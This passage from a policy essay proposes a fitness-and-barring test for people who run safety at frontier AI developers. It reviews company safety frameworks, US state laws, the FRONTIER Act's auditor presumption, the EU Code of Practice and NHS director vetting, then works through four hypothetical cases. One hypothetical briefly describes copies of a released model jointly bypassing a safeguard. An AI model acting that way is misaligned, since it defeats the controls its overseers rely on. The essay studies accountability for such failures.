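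Safety leads would be especially exposed to this risk, since governments buy AI systems and may want a model that its developer considers unsafe. A draft Chinese rule shows how the pressure could work. According to Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data*, the rule would give data protection officers at large platforms a veto over how their companies process data, and would require them to report risks and violations to the CAC or the police. Many safety leads lack such a veto. But if the regulator can also end an officer's career under a loosely worded law, the officer has good reason to use the veto as the regulator prefers.

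## Who runs safety at AI developers and what the law asks of them

An AI developer can appoint almost anyone to run safety, since no US or European regulator has to approve the choice. Developers' own documents differ on how much power the post carries and whether one person holds it. Laws and bills on frontier AI have begun to mention the people who run safety, mainly to check that their employers have given them authority, but none includes a test of whether they are fit to use it.

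### The post inside the companies

Anthropic's frontier AI framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, creates an unusually well-defined post, the responsible scaling officer. Under the May 2025 version, which Anthropic has since revised, this officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. The officer also oversees resources for carrying out the policy, receives staff reports of possible breaches and tells the board about the serious ones. Staff can take complaints about the officer to board members. The policy appears to have no rule for when the officer and the chief executive disagree.

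In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A chief executive would find it harder to ignore a co-founder than an ordinary employee. But Kaplan helped lead the research that produced the models, so he was partly checking his own work.

OpenAI divides responsibility for safety among its staff, chief executive and board. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides and can reject the group's advice. The board can reverse that decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, oversees the process and can hold back a release.

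In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, who runs its work on severe risks, and a few weeks later it hired someone from Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this person was unfit, but the hire shows that senior safety staff do move between a small group of rivals, as the signatory does in the AI example. OpenAI's wider safety leadership also changed during 2026, and the company reportedly merged its top safety post with research.

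A reasonable argument for such a merger is that someone who runs research can change how the company trains a model, while a separate safety lead may only be able to object once the model exists. But a control function is supposed to check the business, and a head of research has a strong interest in releasing the models. Thomas Haider did not have this conflict at MoneyGram, because he did not run the sales department whose outlets he was supposed to close.

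Other developers' documents make it harder to identify one responsible person. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had internal councils review risky models. Meta's framework from the same month referred to senior decision-makers without naming a post. xAI wrote in August 2025 that it intended to designate "risk owners" for particular risks. A council may make better decisions than one person, but if it approves a misleading report, a regulator would have to work out what each member knew. UK banks avoid part of this problem because each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities.

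### The clause New York dropped

A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to have a written safety protocol designating "senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the bill.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act*, published in early January 2026, still listed designating senior personnel among developers' duties. But the amendment replaced the whole text. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

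The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause. A large developer must describe its "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of its framework, which it could do by describing a committee. It must also give the state three contacts, but the main contact's only duty is to receive official inquiries, so a company lawyer could fill the role.

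The amendment also removed a duty to record specific tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The loss of these records may matter more to an accused safety lead than the lost clause, because they could show whether the signatory in the AI example reported a result honestly. Developers must still publish summaries of their risk assessments, but a summary may be the document in dispute.

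Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The amendment put a new office in charge of the law, within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the office within 72 hours and regularly send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration statement, but only the state's attorney general can sue over false safety claims or a breach of the developer's framework.

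The choice of department could matter because National Law Review expects it to examine AI developers as intensively as it examines financial firms' cybersecurity. The department's cybersecurity rules already require those firms to have a chief information security officer, who must sign an annual compliance statement with the firm's most senior executive. The new office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. It could probably use this power to require developers to name their safety leads, and perhaps to have those leads sign the developers' reports. It would be much harder to read the Act as letting the office reject a safety lead.

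### Auditing a safety lead's authority

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, and the Act specifically mentions the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for "such implementation". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) takes "such implementation" to mean putting the developer's framework into practice, and notes that the Act does not define internal controls.

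The Act does not directly require developers to designate anyone, but an auditor would presumably criticise a company that had not. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects auditors to look for clear lines of accountability and to check whether the people responsible have enough authority and resources. The law firm suggests measures such as a chief AI safety officer, board oversight of catastrophic risk, and written procedures for escalating incidents.

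This could help with the worry that a safety lead will be blamed for decisions they had no power to change. At Sonali Bank, the board might have learned from such an audit that Steven Smith's department could not do its work, which Smith himself failed to tell them. The audit would have been less useful at MoneyGram, where Haider had the authority but did not use it. An auditor who assesses "empowerment" is judging the company, and could give full marks to a developer whose safety lead is powerful but dishonest.

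The audit could also harm a safety lead unfairly. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets, security-sensitive material and anything other laws require it to withhold, but the Act does not list personal privacy as a separate ground. A published report could therefore criticise the "chief AI safety officer", and the Act does not entitle that person to see the criticism first or reply to it. In UK finance, a person criticised in a regulator's notice would normally have a right of reply if the notice used a job title that fits only them.

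The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bring nearly identical wording into federal law. Section 4(c) would require an annual audit that assesses the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for implementation of such framework". It would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

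The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a type of auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The annual audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while this organisation would judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions were good enough. Its public reports could omit personal information if disclosure would clearly invade someone's privacy. The bill does not expressly extend this protection to the annual audits.

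The bill requires much more of the people who check developers than of the people who run safety inside them. An organisation applying for a licence would have to describe its assessors' technical qualifications and audit whether its own staff and leaders are independent of the AI industry. Its lead partner would sign each report to certify that it was accurate and left out nothing material. The bill does not require a developer's safety lead to have any qualifications or to sign anything.

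The federal bill would also override some state rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state that wanted its own fitness test for safety leads could argue that the bill overrides only rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. But a court might disagree, because the bill defines auditing broadly enough to cover some outside approvals that a developer needs before building or releasing a model.

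### California and the European Union

California's *SB 53* has applied since January 2026. Morrison Foerster points out that it requires the same kind of framework as the amended New York law, so it also has a clause on internal governance and none on designated senior personnel. Its most direct provision about safety staff bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations of the law.

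Illinois copied this protection, but New York did not. In Illinois, a large developer must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously, and must update them every month on its investigation. It must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with an officer or director accused in the report. A safety lead who discovers that the chief executive has misled a regulator would have a safer way to report it than compliance officers often have. Staff can use the same system to report a safety lead who has misled a regulator.

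The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about how to organise the work. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Signatories commit to "defining clear responsibilities" for managing severe risks "across all levels of the organisation" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial copy). They must also give the people responsible appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture.

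The detailed measure under this commitment separates the people responsible for a risk from those who monitor it. Under the measure, a developer should give the monitoring role to a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for research or product development. A developer that combined its only senior safety post with responsibility for research would probably fall short, but it could still comply by giving the monitoring role to somebody else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, xAI has signed its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

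The Code gives regulators a useful question to ask about a safety lead's independence, but like the American laws, it leaves the choice of person to the company. Someone another regulator had found dishonest could hold the monitoring role as long as they did not also run research.

### Companies pay the penalties

Under all of these laws, the ordinary penalties fall on developers. Only the federal bill adds a punishment aimed at individuals.

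| Law or bill | When it applies | Maximum penalty for a developer | Specific penalty for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| Illinois Act | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
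| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Not yet law | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Up to ten years in prison for wilfully breaking an emergency order |

The New York and Illinois laws both set a $1,000 daily fine for any person who operates a large frontier model without registering. Both define "person" to include individuals, but in practice the operator will be a company.

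Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knew about it and acted with the developer. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or told others to break it, could go to prison, including a chief executive who ignored it and a safety lead who knowingly helped. This penalty would not apply to the misreported test in the AI example, since no order existed at the time. The bill also would not bar offenders from safety roles, so a person could serve a sentence for defying an emergency order and then run safety at another developer.

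Prosecutors could still use more general laws. Someone who knowingly gave the Department of Commerce false test results could face the same kind of charge as the Davis-Besse engineers. The legal position would be less clear in a state case, where a developer might only have published the false results on its website.

A finding against the developer would not always reveal much about the signatory. New York and Illinois prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could therefore break the law through an honest but unreasonable mistake. The equivalent federal clause applies only if the developer knew its statement was inaccurate or misleading, so a federal finding would be stronger evidence that somebody at the company had lied, although it might not identify who.

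### The auditor who has to prove it was ignored

The rebuttable presumption in the FRONTIER Act applies to auditors. Section 3(c) requires the Under Secretary to write rules for revoking a verification organisation's licence, including one that would apply when a model the organisation has verified turns out not to have acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The bill defines acceptable protection as enough to make the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, so a model could fail this test without causing a disaster.

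The auditing organisation would then lose its licence unless it demonstrated that it had identified the problem in one of its formal reports, that it had recommended an adequate fix, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make the fix. Once a failure occurs, the law in effect presumes that the auditor was at fault. The word "demonstrates" suggests that the auditor would have the burden of persuasion.

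Suppose a verified model fails because its safeguards do not stop it from helping users to design a biological weapon. The outcome for the auditor would depend on what it had done:

| What the auditor did | Would it keep its licence? |
|---|---|
| Reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored | Yes |
| Reported the weakness but recommended too weak a fix, which the developer made | No |
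| Mentioned the weakness in a meeting but left it out of its reports | No |
| Used the best available tests and still missed the weakness | No |

This is stricter than the UK's repealed presumption about bank managers, because an auditor that took every reasonable step but missed a flaw would still lose its licence. It is also stricter than the US health department's presumption about company officers, which requires some evidence of personal fault.

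Two arguments support this strictness. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, and the threat of losing its licence counters that incentive. The bill also protects licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence would be the main penalty they had to fear. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

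But auditors might respond by reporting every possible weakness and recommending a fix for each, so that they could later prove they had warned the developer. Developers would struggle to pick out the serious problems, and an auditor might keep its licence because one of its many warnings happened to be right. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to apply the rule if only a few organisations had licences, since revoking one could leave several developers without an auditor. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many licensed organisations exist and whether they can meet demand.

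A safety lead would find it harder than an auditor to prove that they gave a warning, because they would usually depend on records that their employer holds. A verification organisation would send its reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the government would already have a copy.

The penalty also falls on the organisation, so the lead partner who signed a bad report could join another licensed auditor, just as the signatory in the AI example joined a rival developer. The Under Secretary would see the new firm's description of its assessors' qualifications when the firm applied for a licence, but the bill does not expressly disqualify people who worked for an auditor that lost its licence.

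### No public findings yet

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have publicly found that a developer broke any of these laws. OpenAI had security incidents during the year, but they do not seem to have led to such a finding. The lack of findings is weak evidence of how well developers have behaved, because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect and California's has been in effect for less than a year.

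In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that, on its reading, the framework did not require those safeguards for that model. An ambiguous framework makes it hard to show that a company broke its promise, and harder to show that a particular employee knew it was doing so.

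Even a successful case might not produce a usable finding about a person. Attorneys general can settle with a company without deciding who was responsible, and the company's penalty does not depend on identifying that person. A fitness test that relied only on findings under these laws would have no cases to use now and might have few later.

### Rival designs for a US regulator

Several AI leaders have suggested institutions that would go further than the state laws. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on FINRA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the agency he wants to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety. Neither proposal appears to include a fitness test for safety leads, but FINRA and the FAA both regulate people as well as companies.

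FINRA can exclude individual brokers from the industry. The FAA licenses pilots and mechanics, and federal rules require large scheduled airlines to have a director of safety who is qualified through training, experience and expertise. An airline must tell the FAA within ten days if the director changes or the post becomes vacant. An AI agency that copied only the FAA's aircraft certification system would test models and leave developers free to choose their safety leads. If it also adopted the rules on airline managers, it could at least require each developer to have a qualified safety lead and to report when that person left.

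Other designs rely on outside auditors or voluntary cooperation. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, which would also have the federal government license verification organisations. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. A voluntary accord followed in September. Voluntary schemes can be quick to set up, and developers could use one to exchange references about safety staff. But such schemes cannot keep an unfit person out of the industry, because a developer that wants to hire that person can decline to take part.

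### Why UK finance has no separate AI post

UK financial regulators already vet senior managers, so they could have created an approved post for AI. In a 2022 discussion paper, they asked whether to make a specific senior manager responsible for it. Most respondents thought the existing regime was sufficient, according to feedback the regulators published a year later. The regulators have not created such a post.

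Banks use AI in lending, fraud detection, customer service and many other areas, and a senior manager is already responsible for each of them. The head of lending remains accountable for unfair loan decisions whether an employee or a model makes them. Larger firms also have an approved chief operations officer who is responsible for technology. A separate AI post might encourage the other managers to think they aren't responsible for AI risks.

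The regulators are still working out what this accountability means in practice. In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review, led by its executive Sheldon Mills, to examine how AI could change retail financial services and how regulation should respond. The same month, a committee of MPs urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects senior managers to have about the AI systems they use. A manager may be responsible for a model that neither they nor its supplier fully understands, and it is not obvious what would then count as reasonable steps.

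The UK's reasons for not having an AI post do not apply well to AI developers. A bank can add AI to the duties of managers whom a regulator has already approved. No regulator has vetted an AI developer's chief executive or head of research, so the developer has no approved post to which it could add AI duties.

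## What the cases share, and a test for AI safety leads

Regulators in the UK, the US and China can bar people for quite different reasons. The comparison below shows, for each of the main cases and rules, what started the process, what the person had to know and who had to prove it.

| Case or rule | Trigger | Mental state required | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrimjee and Smith, UK compliance officers | Poor compliance work | None; lack of competence was enough | Regulator (Smith settled) |
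| Jes Staley, Barclays | Misleading letter to the regulator | Recklessness | Regulator |
| Thomas Haider, MoneyGram | Failure to act on fraud warnings | Wilful violation, which he did not admit | Government, in court (he settled) |
| Jeffrey Kirkpatrick, Hamilton | Weak response to repeated warnings | Knowing what he was doing, but not that it broke a rule | SEC (he settled) |
| Purdue executives | Their own convictions | None | Prosecutors for the conviction; exclusion was then at the health department's discretion |
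| Disqualified US brokers | A listed event, such as a felony conviction | Depends on the event | Sponsoring firm must justify an exception |
| Davis-Besse engineers | False information about the reactor | Actual knowledge | Regulator, but a bar could start before the hearing |
| China's data protection law | Grave breach by the organisation | None stated | Regulator |

The bars also differ in what they cover and how they end.

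| Case or rule | Scope | Length | Publication | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrimjee and Smith | Compliance and money-laundering reporting | No end date | Named notice and public register | Apply to the regulator |
| Staley | Senior and other influential posts in finance | No end date | Named notice and public register | Apply to the regulator |
| Haider | Compliance work at money transmitters | Three years | Court order and press release | Automatic |
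| Kirkpatrick | Supervisory and compliance roles in the securities industry | No end date | SEC order | Apply after five years |
| Purdue executives | Federal health programmes | 12 years, which a court found unexplained | Public list | Apply, with "reasonable assurances" |
| Disqualified US brokers | Any job at a FINRA firm | Ten years for a felony; no limit for some events | BrokerCheck | A firm applies for them |
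| Davis-Besse engineers | All NRC-licensed work | One or five years | Agency website and Federal Register | Automatic, usually with notice to the agency |
| China's data protection law | Director, senior manager and data protection officer posts | Set by the regulator | Largely at the agency's discretion | Not stated |

Nearly all of these bars depend on the person's own part in what went wrong. Even the Purdue executives, whose offence required no knowledge of the fraud, had admitted having the power to prevent it. Outside China, the public can usually find out who is barred, and almost everyone who is barred has some way to return.

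The cases differ most on what the person had to know. The FCA can bar a compliance officer who acted honestly but did the job badly, while the NRC has to prove that an engineer knew the information was false. In UK finance, the scope of the bar also tends to match the fault, whereas the Purdue exclusions were very broad and very long for an offence that required no knowledge.

American regulators gave little attention to what the person might do next, for example when they decided how long to bar David Geisen. A test for safety leads should require the decision-maker to explain the length of a bar in terms of future risk.

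### Who decides: the experience of England's hospitals

An employer, an industry body or a public agency could judge whether a safety lead is fit for the post. England's National Health Service (NHS) shows what can happen when a government leaves that judgement to employers.

After a public inquiry into poor care at the Mid Staffordshire hospitals, the government promised to let the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services, bar unfit directors. The rules that took effect in November 2014 did not give it that power. Each NHS trust, a local organisation that runs hospitals or other services, judged its own directors, and the CQC checked only the trust's process.

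The government later asked two barristers to review the results. *A review of the Fit and Proper Person Test* (Kark and Russell, 2019) found that trusts checked carefully for bankruptcy and criminal convictions but paid much less attention to competence, and sometimes none. Former employers often wrote bland references, in some cases because they had agreed the wording in a settlement. Directors who had committed serious misconduct found other senior jobs in the health service. After one director faced allegations of bullying, financial impropriety and suppressing whistleblowing, another trust hired him and judged him fit and proper. Nobody kept a central list of directors, although there were probably fewer than 3,500 of them, including people who had left and might return.

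Some trusts also misused the test by reviving old complaints to strengthen a disciplinary case. An employer could therefore pass or fail someone according to whether it wanted to keep them.

Kark and Russell proposed an independent body that could investigate directors and bar them for serious misconduct. They left appointments to the trusts, because boards might feel less responsible for their choices if a regulator approved every director. They also wanted trusts to train weak directors instead of excluding them. According to NHS England's *Appendix 1 recommendations from the Kark Review 2019*, the government accepted the proposals for competence standards, a central database and mandatory references, but rejected the power to bar.

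The UK government changed its position in 2025, when ministers announced in *Leading the NHS* that the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which already regulates 15 professions, would keep a statutory list of people barred from senior NHS management for serious misconduct. The scheme would cover board members and the managers who report directly to them. About 92% of consultation respondents wanted some regulation of managers, as did 79% of the managers who responded, but respondents chose to take part and may not be typical.

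The scheme was still a plan in late 2026. In April the health minister Karin Smyth told MPs that the "planned disbarring system" would stop unsuitable leaders from moving around the NHS, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). In September an inquiry led by Lady Justice Thirlwall reported on how managers at the Countess of Chester Hospital responded to doctors' suspicions that a nurse was harming babies. The inquiry recommended a barring system covering all NHS managers by September 2027, according to Mondaq's *The Thirlwall Report*. That is a wider group than the government intends to cover. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* still refers to "plans" for the scheme.

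That deadline will be hard to meet. The government has to consult for three months on draft legislation and get it through Parliament. The HCPC then has up to a year to write its rules and start the scheme. NHS Employers, in *New regulation NHS managers outcome and next steps*, expected the consultation in late 2026. Funding was also unsettled a year earlier, when Smyth (2025), in *NHS*, accepted that the HCPC could not pay for the scheme with fees from the professions it regulates.

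The NHS's experience is good evidence that employers do not reliably exclude directors who failed at other employers. It does not yet show whether a statutory bar would work better, because nobody has been subject to one.

AI developers would probably have the same problem as the trusts. The rival in the AI example would be judging someone it already wanted to hire, using information from a competitor that might want to praise or blame them unfairly. An industry body like FINRA would understand the work and could perhaps start sooner than a new agency. But FINRA oversees a large industry under the SEC's supervision, whereas a body for frontier AI would depend on a handful of developers for its money and expertise. Those developers might protect one another's staff, or use complaints to keep a competitor's best people out of work.

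A public agency can demand documents and bind developers that would never join a voluntary body, but it is more exposed to political pressure. I would have developers choose and vet their own safety leads, an agency investigate when there was a trigger, and an independent tribunal with technical members decide whether to bar someone. That person could appeal to a court.

Such a system could be small, but its fixed costs per person would be high. The UK government estimated that the NHS scheme would cost £5 million to £10 million to set up. Running it for about 25,000 managers would cost at most £2.75 million a year, or £110 each. If an AI scheme covered 100 people, a set-up cost of £5 million would be £50,000 each. This is a reason to use an existing agency and tribunal where possible. The government chose the HCPC partly because a new regulator could have added more than £10 million.

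### Whom the test covers

Covering only the safety lead would be simplest, but it would give developers a reason to appoint someone with little power, who could take the blame while the people who made the decisions stayed outside the test. It would also miss an executive who releases a model against the safety lead's advice.

Covering that executive also has a drawback. Barring a founder could damage the whole company, so a regulator might hesitate to do it, as China's internet regulator perhaps did with Didi. But the regulator would at least be considering action against the right person, the one who controls the budget. At Sonali Bank, the chief executive controlled the compliance budget, but the FCA barred only the compliance officer.

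A workable law would make each developer name the person who signs its safety reports and everyone who can approve a release over that person's objection. If a committee makes that decision, the developer would have to name every voting member. If the developer names nobody, the chief executive would hold both responsibilities. Anyone who overruled the safety lead would have to record their reasons in a few sentences at the time. This would take little effort and could later settle who was responsible.

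I would leave ordinary researchers and testers out, because Davis-Besse suggests that a rule covering everyone would fall most heavily on the people who write the reports. The drawback is that a tester who secretly falsified results would face only dismissal or prosecution.

### Which findings trigger it

A test could be based on the person's own conduct or on a breach by the developer in the area they are responsible for. Their own conduct is much better evidence of unfitness. Kark and Russell's list of serious misconduct includes dishonesty, falsifying or concealing information, failing without good reason to give evidence to official investigations, and punishing whistleblowers.

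Kark and Russell found it harder to decide whether bad management should lead to a bar. At first they wanted to leave it out, since training can help people who are struggling. Witnesses persuaded them to include reckless mismanagement that compromises patient safety, which they thought would cover the conduct behind some of the NHS's best-known failures. The CQC's definition of mismanagement was broader and included passing inaccurate information to a public authority without taking competent steps to check it. Under Kark and Russell's proposal, this would lead to a bar only if it was reckless and compromised patient safety.

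The same approach suggests three grounds for barring a safety lead or the executive above them:

- giving a regulator, an auditor, the board or the public safety information that they know is false or misleading, or recklessly ignoring the risk that it is
- punishing or silencing staff who raise safety concerns
- recklessly disregarding the developer's own frontier AI framework in a way that creates a serious risk

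For now, employers would still deal with ordinary incompetence. This would let some unsuitable people keep their jobs, perhaps including someone as overstretched as Steven Smith but more honest with the board. That is acceptable until there is a better standard for judging competence.

A finding against the developer should open an inquiry into the people it had named, but should never be enough by itself to bar them. Staff, auditors and other regulators should also be able to refer cases, because companies often settle before anyone decides who was at fault. Kark and Russell proposed rejecting individuals' complaints that had no reasonable prospect of proving serious misconduct, and a similar filter would protect safety leads from campaigns by critics of their employer.

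### When a presumption applies and what rebuts it

A presumption is useful where the person can probably explain what happened. If an agency or court has found that a safety report was materially false, the law could presume that the safety lead who signed it knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. The presumption would place only a burden of production on the safety lead. If they produced credible evidence to the contrary, the agency would have to prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

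Making the signatory prove their innocence would catch more unfit people. The earlier comparison of the harms from the two mistakes, C/(C + H), could justify it if an unfit safety lead would do enough harm. But the developer usually holds the records, so the heavier burden would mainly punish people whose former employers were uncooperative. The lighter burden is also far less strict than the FRONTIER Act's rule for auditors. The law should require developers to preserve test logs and messages and share them with the accused. If a developer destroyed them, the presumption against its former employee should lapse.

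A safety lead should get credit for warnings that were specific and reached someone who could act on them in time. A list of every imaginable danger should not earn credit, because safety leads would then write one for each release. A private warning should not excuse a reassuring report, as Andrew Siemaszko's case shows.

Lack of authority or budget should excuse a safety lead for a release they could not stop or tests they could not afford, but not for telling the regulator that the tests were thorough. They needed neither money nor permission to describe the tests accurately.

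Someone who relied on standards accepted at the time should also have a defence, provided they disclosed the known limits of the tests. The tribunal should judge the methods by what competent testers were using on the day of the signature, not by what people learned afterwards. Developers could all adopt the same weak methods and call them accepted, so the opinion of competent testers outside the industry should carry more weight than common practice among developers.

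### Scope, length and return

Kark and Russell would have allowed bars lasting months, years or life, but no conditions on a person's work. Organisations responding to the later NHS consultation said a choice between a bar and nothing lacked nuance, and asked for warnings, suspensions and conditions. The government had not decided whether to allow them. Lesser penalties are worth having for AI because a tribunal that can only end someone's career may leave clear misconduct unpunished.

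I would base the scope and length of a ban on the type of fault. A reckless safety lead would lose the right to run a safety function or approve safety reports for up to three years. A dishonest one would lose those rights and the right to approve releases for up to five years, with longer bans only for repeated or exceptionally dangerous deception. Both could still do technical research. These numbers are guesses, since no study shows what length works best. But AI changes so quickly that even a three-year absence from safety leadership would be a severe penalty.

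The shorter bar would end automatically. A person barred for dishonesty would have to apply to return, with a developer to sponsor them and an outside expert to review their first reports. Doing research in the meantime would give them a chance to show honesty, which a total ban would not.

The order would need to describe tasks instead of job titles, since a developer could otherwise avoid it by renaming the post. The developer should also have a legal duty not to give a barred person those tasks. Employers in England already have a similar duty under the barring list for teachers.

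Kark and Russell saw no alternative to interim suspensions where there was a significant risk of public harm. Geisen's experience is a reason to limit them. A judge should approve each suspension, and it should lapse after perhaps three months unless a full hearing has begun. Kark and Russell also proposed a five-year limit on old allegations, with exceptions in the public interest. Allegations of deliberately hiding test results should be one of the exceptions, because a dangerous capability may not become apparent for years.

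### Publication when the details are dangerous

A full public account of a false safety report might reveal how to get a model to help with a biological weapon or where a developer's security is weak. But if the agency published nothing, the next employer could hire the person without knowing about the report. An entry with only a name and a date would warn employers, but outsiders could not tell whether it concerned a serious lie or a political dispute.

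A compromise is to publish the person's name, the tasks covered, the end date, the rule they broke, and whether the tribunal found dishonesty or recklessness. The technical evidence would go in a closed annex. The accused, their lawyer and the appeal court must be able to read everything in it that the tribunal relied on, or a weak case would be impossible to challenge. An independent reviewer could check the annex every year and release whatever was no longer dangerous.

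Names should normally stay private until the tribunal has decided, though a prospective employer could learn in confidence about an open inquiry. The public entry should link to any appeal. Anyone else the tribunal criticises should have a right to reply, even if the decision does not use their name or title.

### Four people before the tribunal

Suppose that a law contained these choices and the following four safety leads came within it.

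Anna signed a report stating that outside testers had worked for six weeks and found no sign that a model could help design a dangerous virus, but they had worked for only four days, and two of their 50 attempts had succeeded. Her signature on a false report triggers the presumption. She replies that a deputy gave her a summary, but the developer's messages show that she read the results and asked the deputy to leave them out, so she would face the longer bar. If she had seen only the summary and had no reason to doubt it, the agency would probably lose. The deputy had no named role, so only the developer or prosecutors could act against him.

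Ben wrote to his chief executive that a model's safeguards did not meet the company's framework and recommended a month's delay. She released the model the next day, and criminals used it to shut down a hospital's computers. Ben keeps his post because his warning was specific and reached the person who could act. The inquiry turns to the chief executive, who would have to produce the reasons she recorded. She might keep her post if they included a credible second opinion that the safeguards were adequate, but not if she had only noted a competitor's launch date. Ben's position would be much worse if he had then signed a public statement that the safeguards complied, because his warning would prove that he knew the statement was false.

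Carol's team used the best methods independent testers had at the time. She disclosed in her report that the team had not tested many copies of the model working together. After release, a group of copies bypassed a safeguard in a way nobody had seen before. Carol made no false statement and took no reckless risk, so the tribunal has no grounds to bar her, however much harm followed. The developer may still owe a penalty. Another safety lead who ignored the same failure a year after Carol's developer had published it could not claim that it was new.

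David resigned two months before a regulator found that a report he had signed was false, and he now runs safety at a rival. The test still applies to him because it covers anyone who held a named role when the conduct took place. He gets access to his old employer's records, and his new employer learns about the inquiry in confidence. He can continue working unless a judge suspends him. If he moved abroad, an order against him would have no force there, but foreign employers could still learn of it from the public entry.

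In David's case, the AI example, the result depends on what he knew. We cannot tell that from his resignation, since he may have left to escape the inquiry or because he objected to what the company was doing.

### Objections

A shortage of qualified people may limit how strict the test can be. Kark and Russell heard repeatedly that hospitals struggled to find senior executives, and a 2018 survey found that 37% of trusts had at least one executive vacancy on their boards. They concluded that directors should be barred only for clearly defined misconduct, so that people who were trying hard and failing would not fear being barred. AI needs the same restraint, because experienced safety leads may be scarcer than hospital directors. A shortage makes it more harmful to exclude honest people, but it doesn't justify appointing a dishonest one. A safety lead who hides results may do more harm than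 a vacancy, because everyone else assumes that somebody is checking.

Developers could also use the test to find scapegoats. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, AI systems and institutions make accountability impossible. Responsibility may be spread over too many people, for example, while the AI system cannot meaningfully be punished. They also cite research suggesting that organisations sometimes benefit from such arrangements and preserve them. If they are right, a law that requires a culprit for every AI accident will often result in blaming the wrong one.

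The test above avoids some of this because it covers what people said and decided, rather than everything the model did. A person chose to sign Anna's report, even if nobody can fully explain the model's behaviour. The test also covers the executives who can overrule the safety lead, which makes it harder to shift blame to more junior staff. It would not stop a developer from quietly shaping the evidence, so access to records is very important.

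Fear of being barred might make people less candid about their mistakes. Mondaq's *Has The NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?* accepts that staff who expect punishment for honest errors are less likely to report them, but argues that some NHS organisations became so anxious to avoid blame that they failed to confront misconduct. A doctors' representative told Kark and Russell that the possibility of a bar "would go a long way to end the culture of silence" around bullying, but nobody has measured the effect. The incentives look better if hiding a bad result can trigger the test but reporting one never can. Promptly correcting a false report should also count strongly in the person's favour. Some safety leads would still write less down, and a legal duty to keep records could only partly prevent this.

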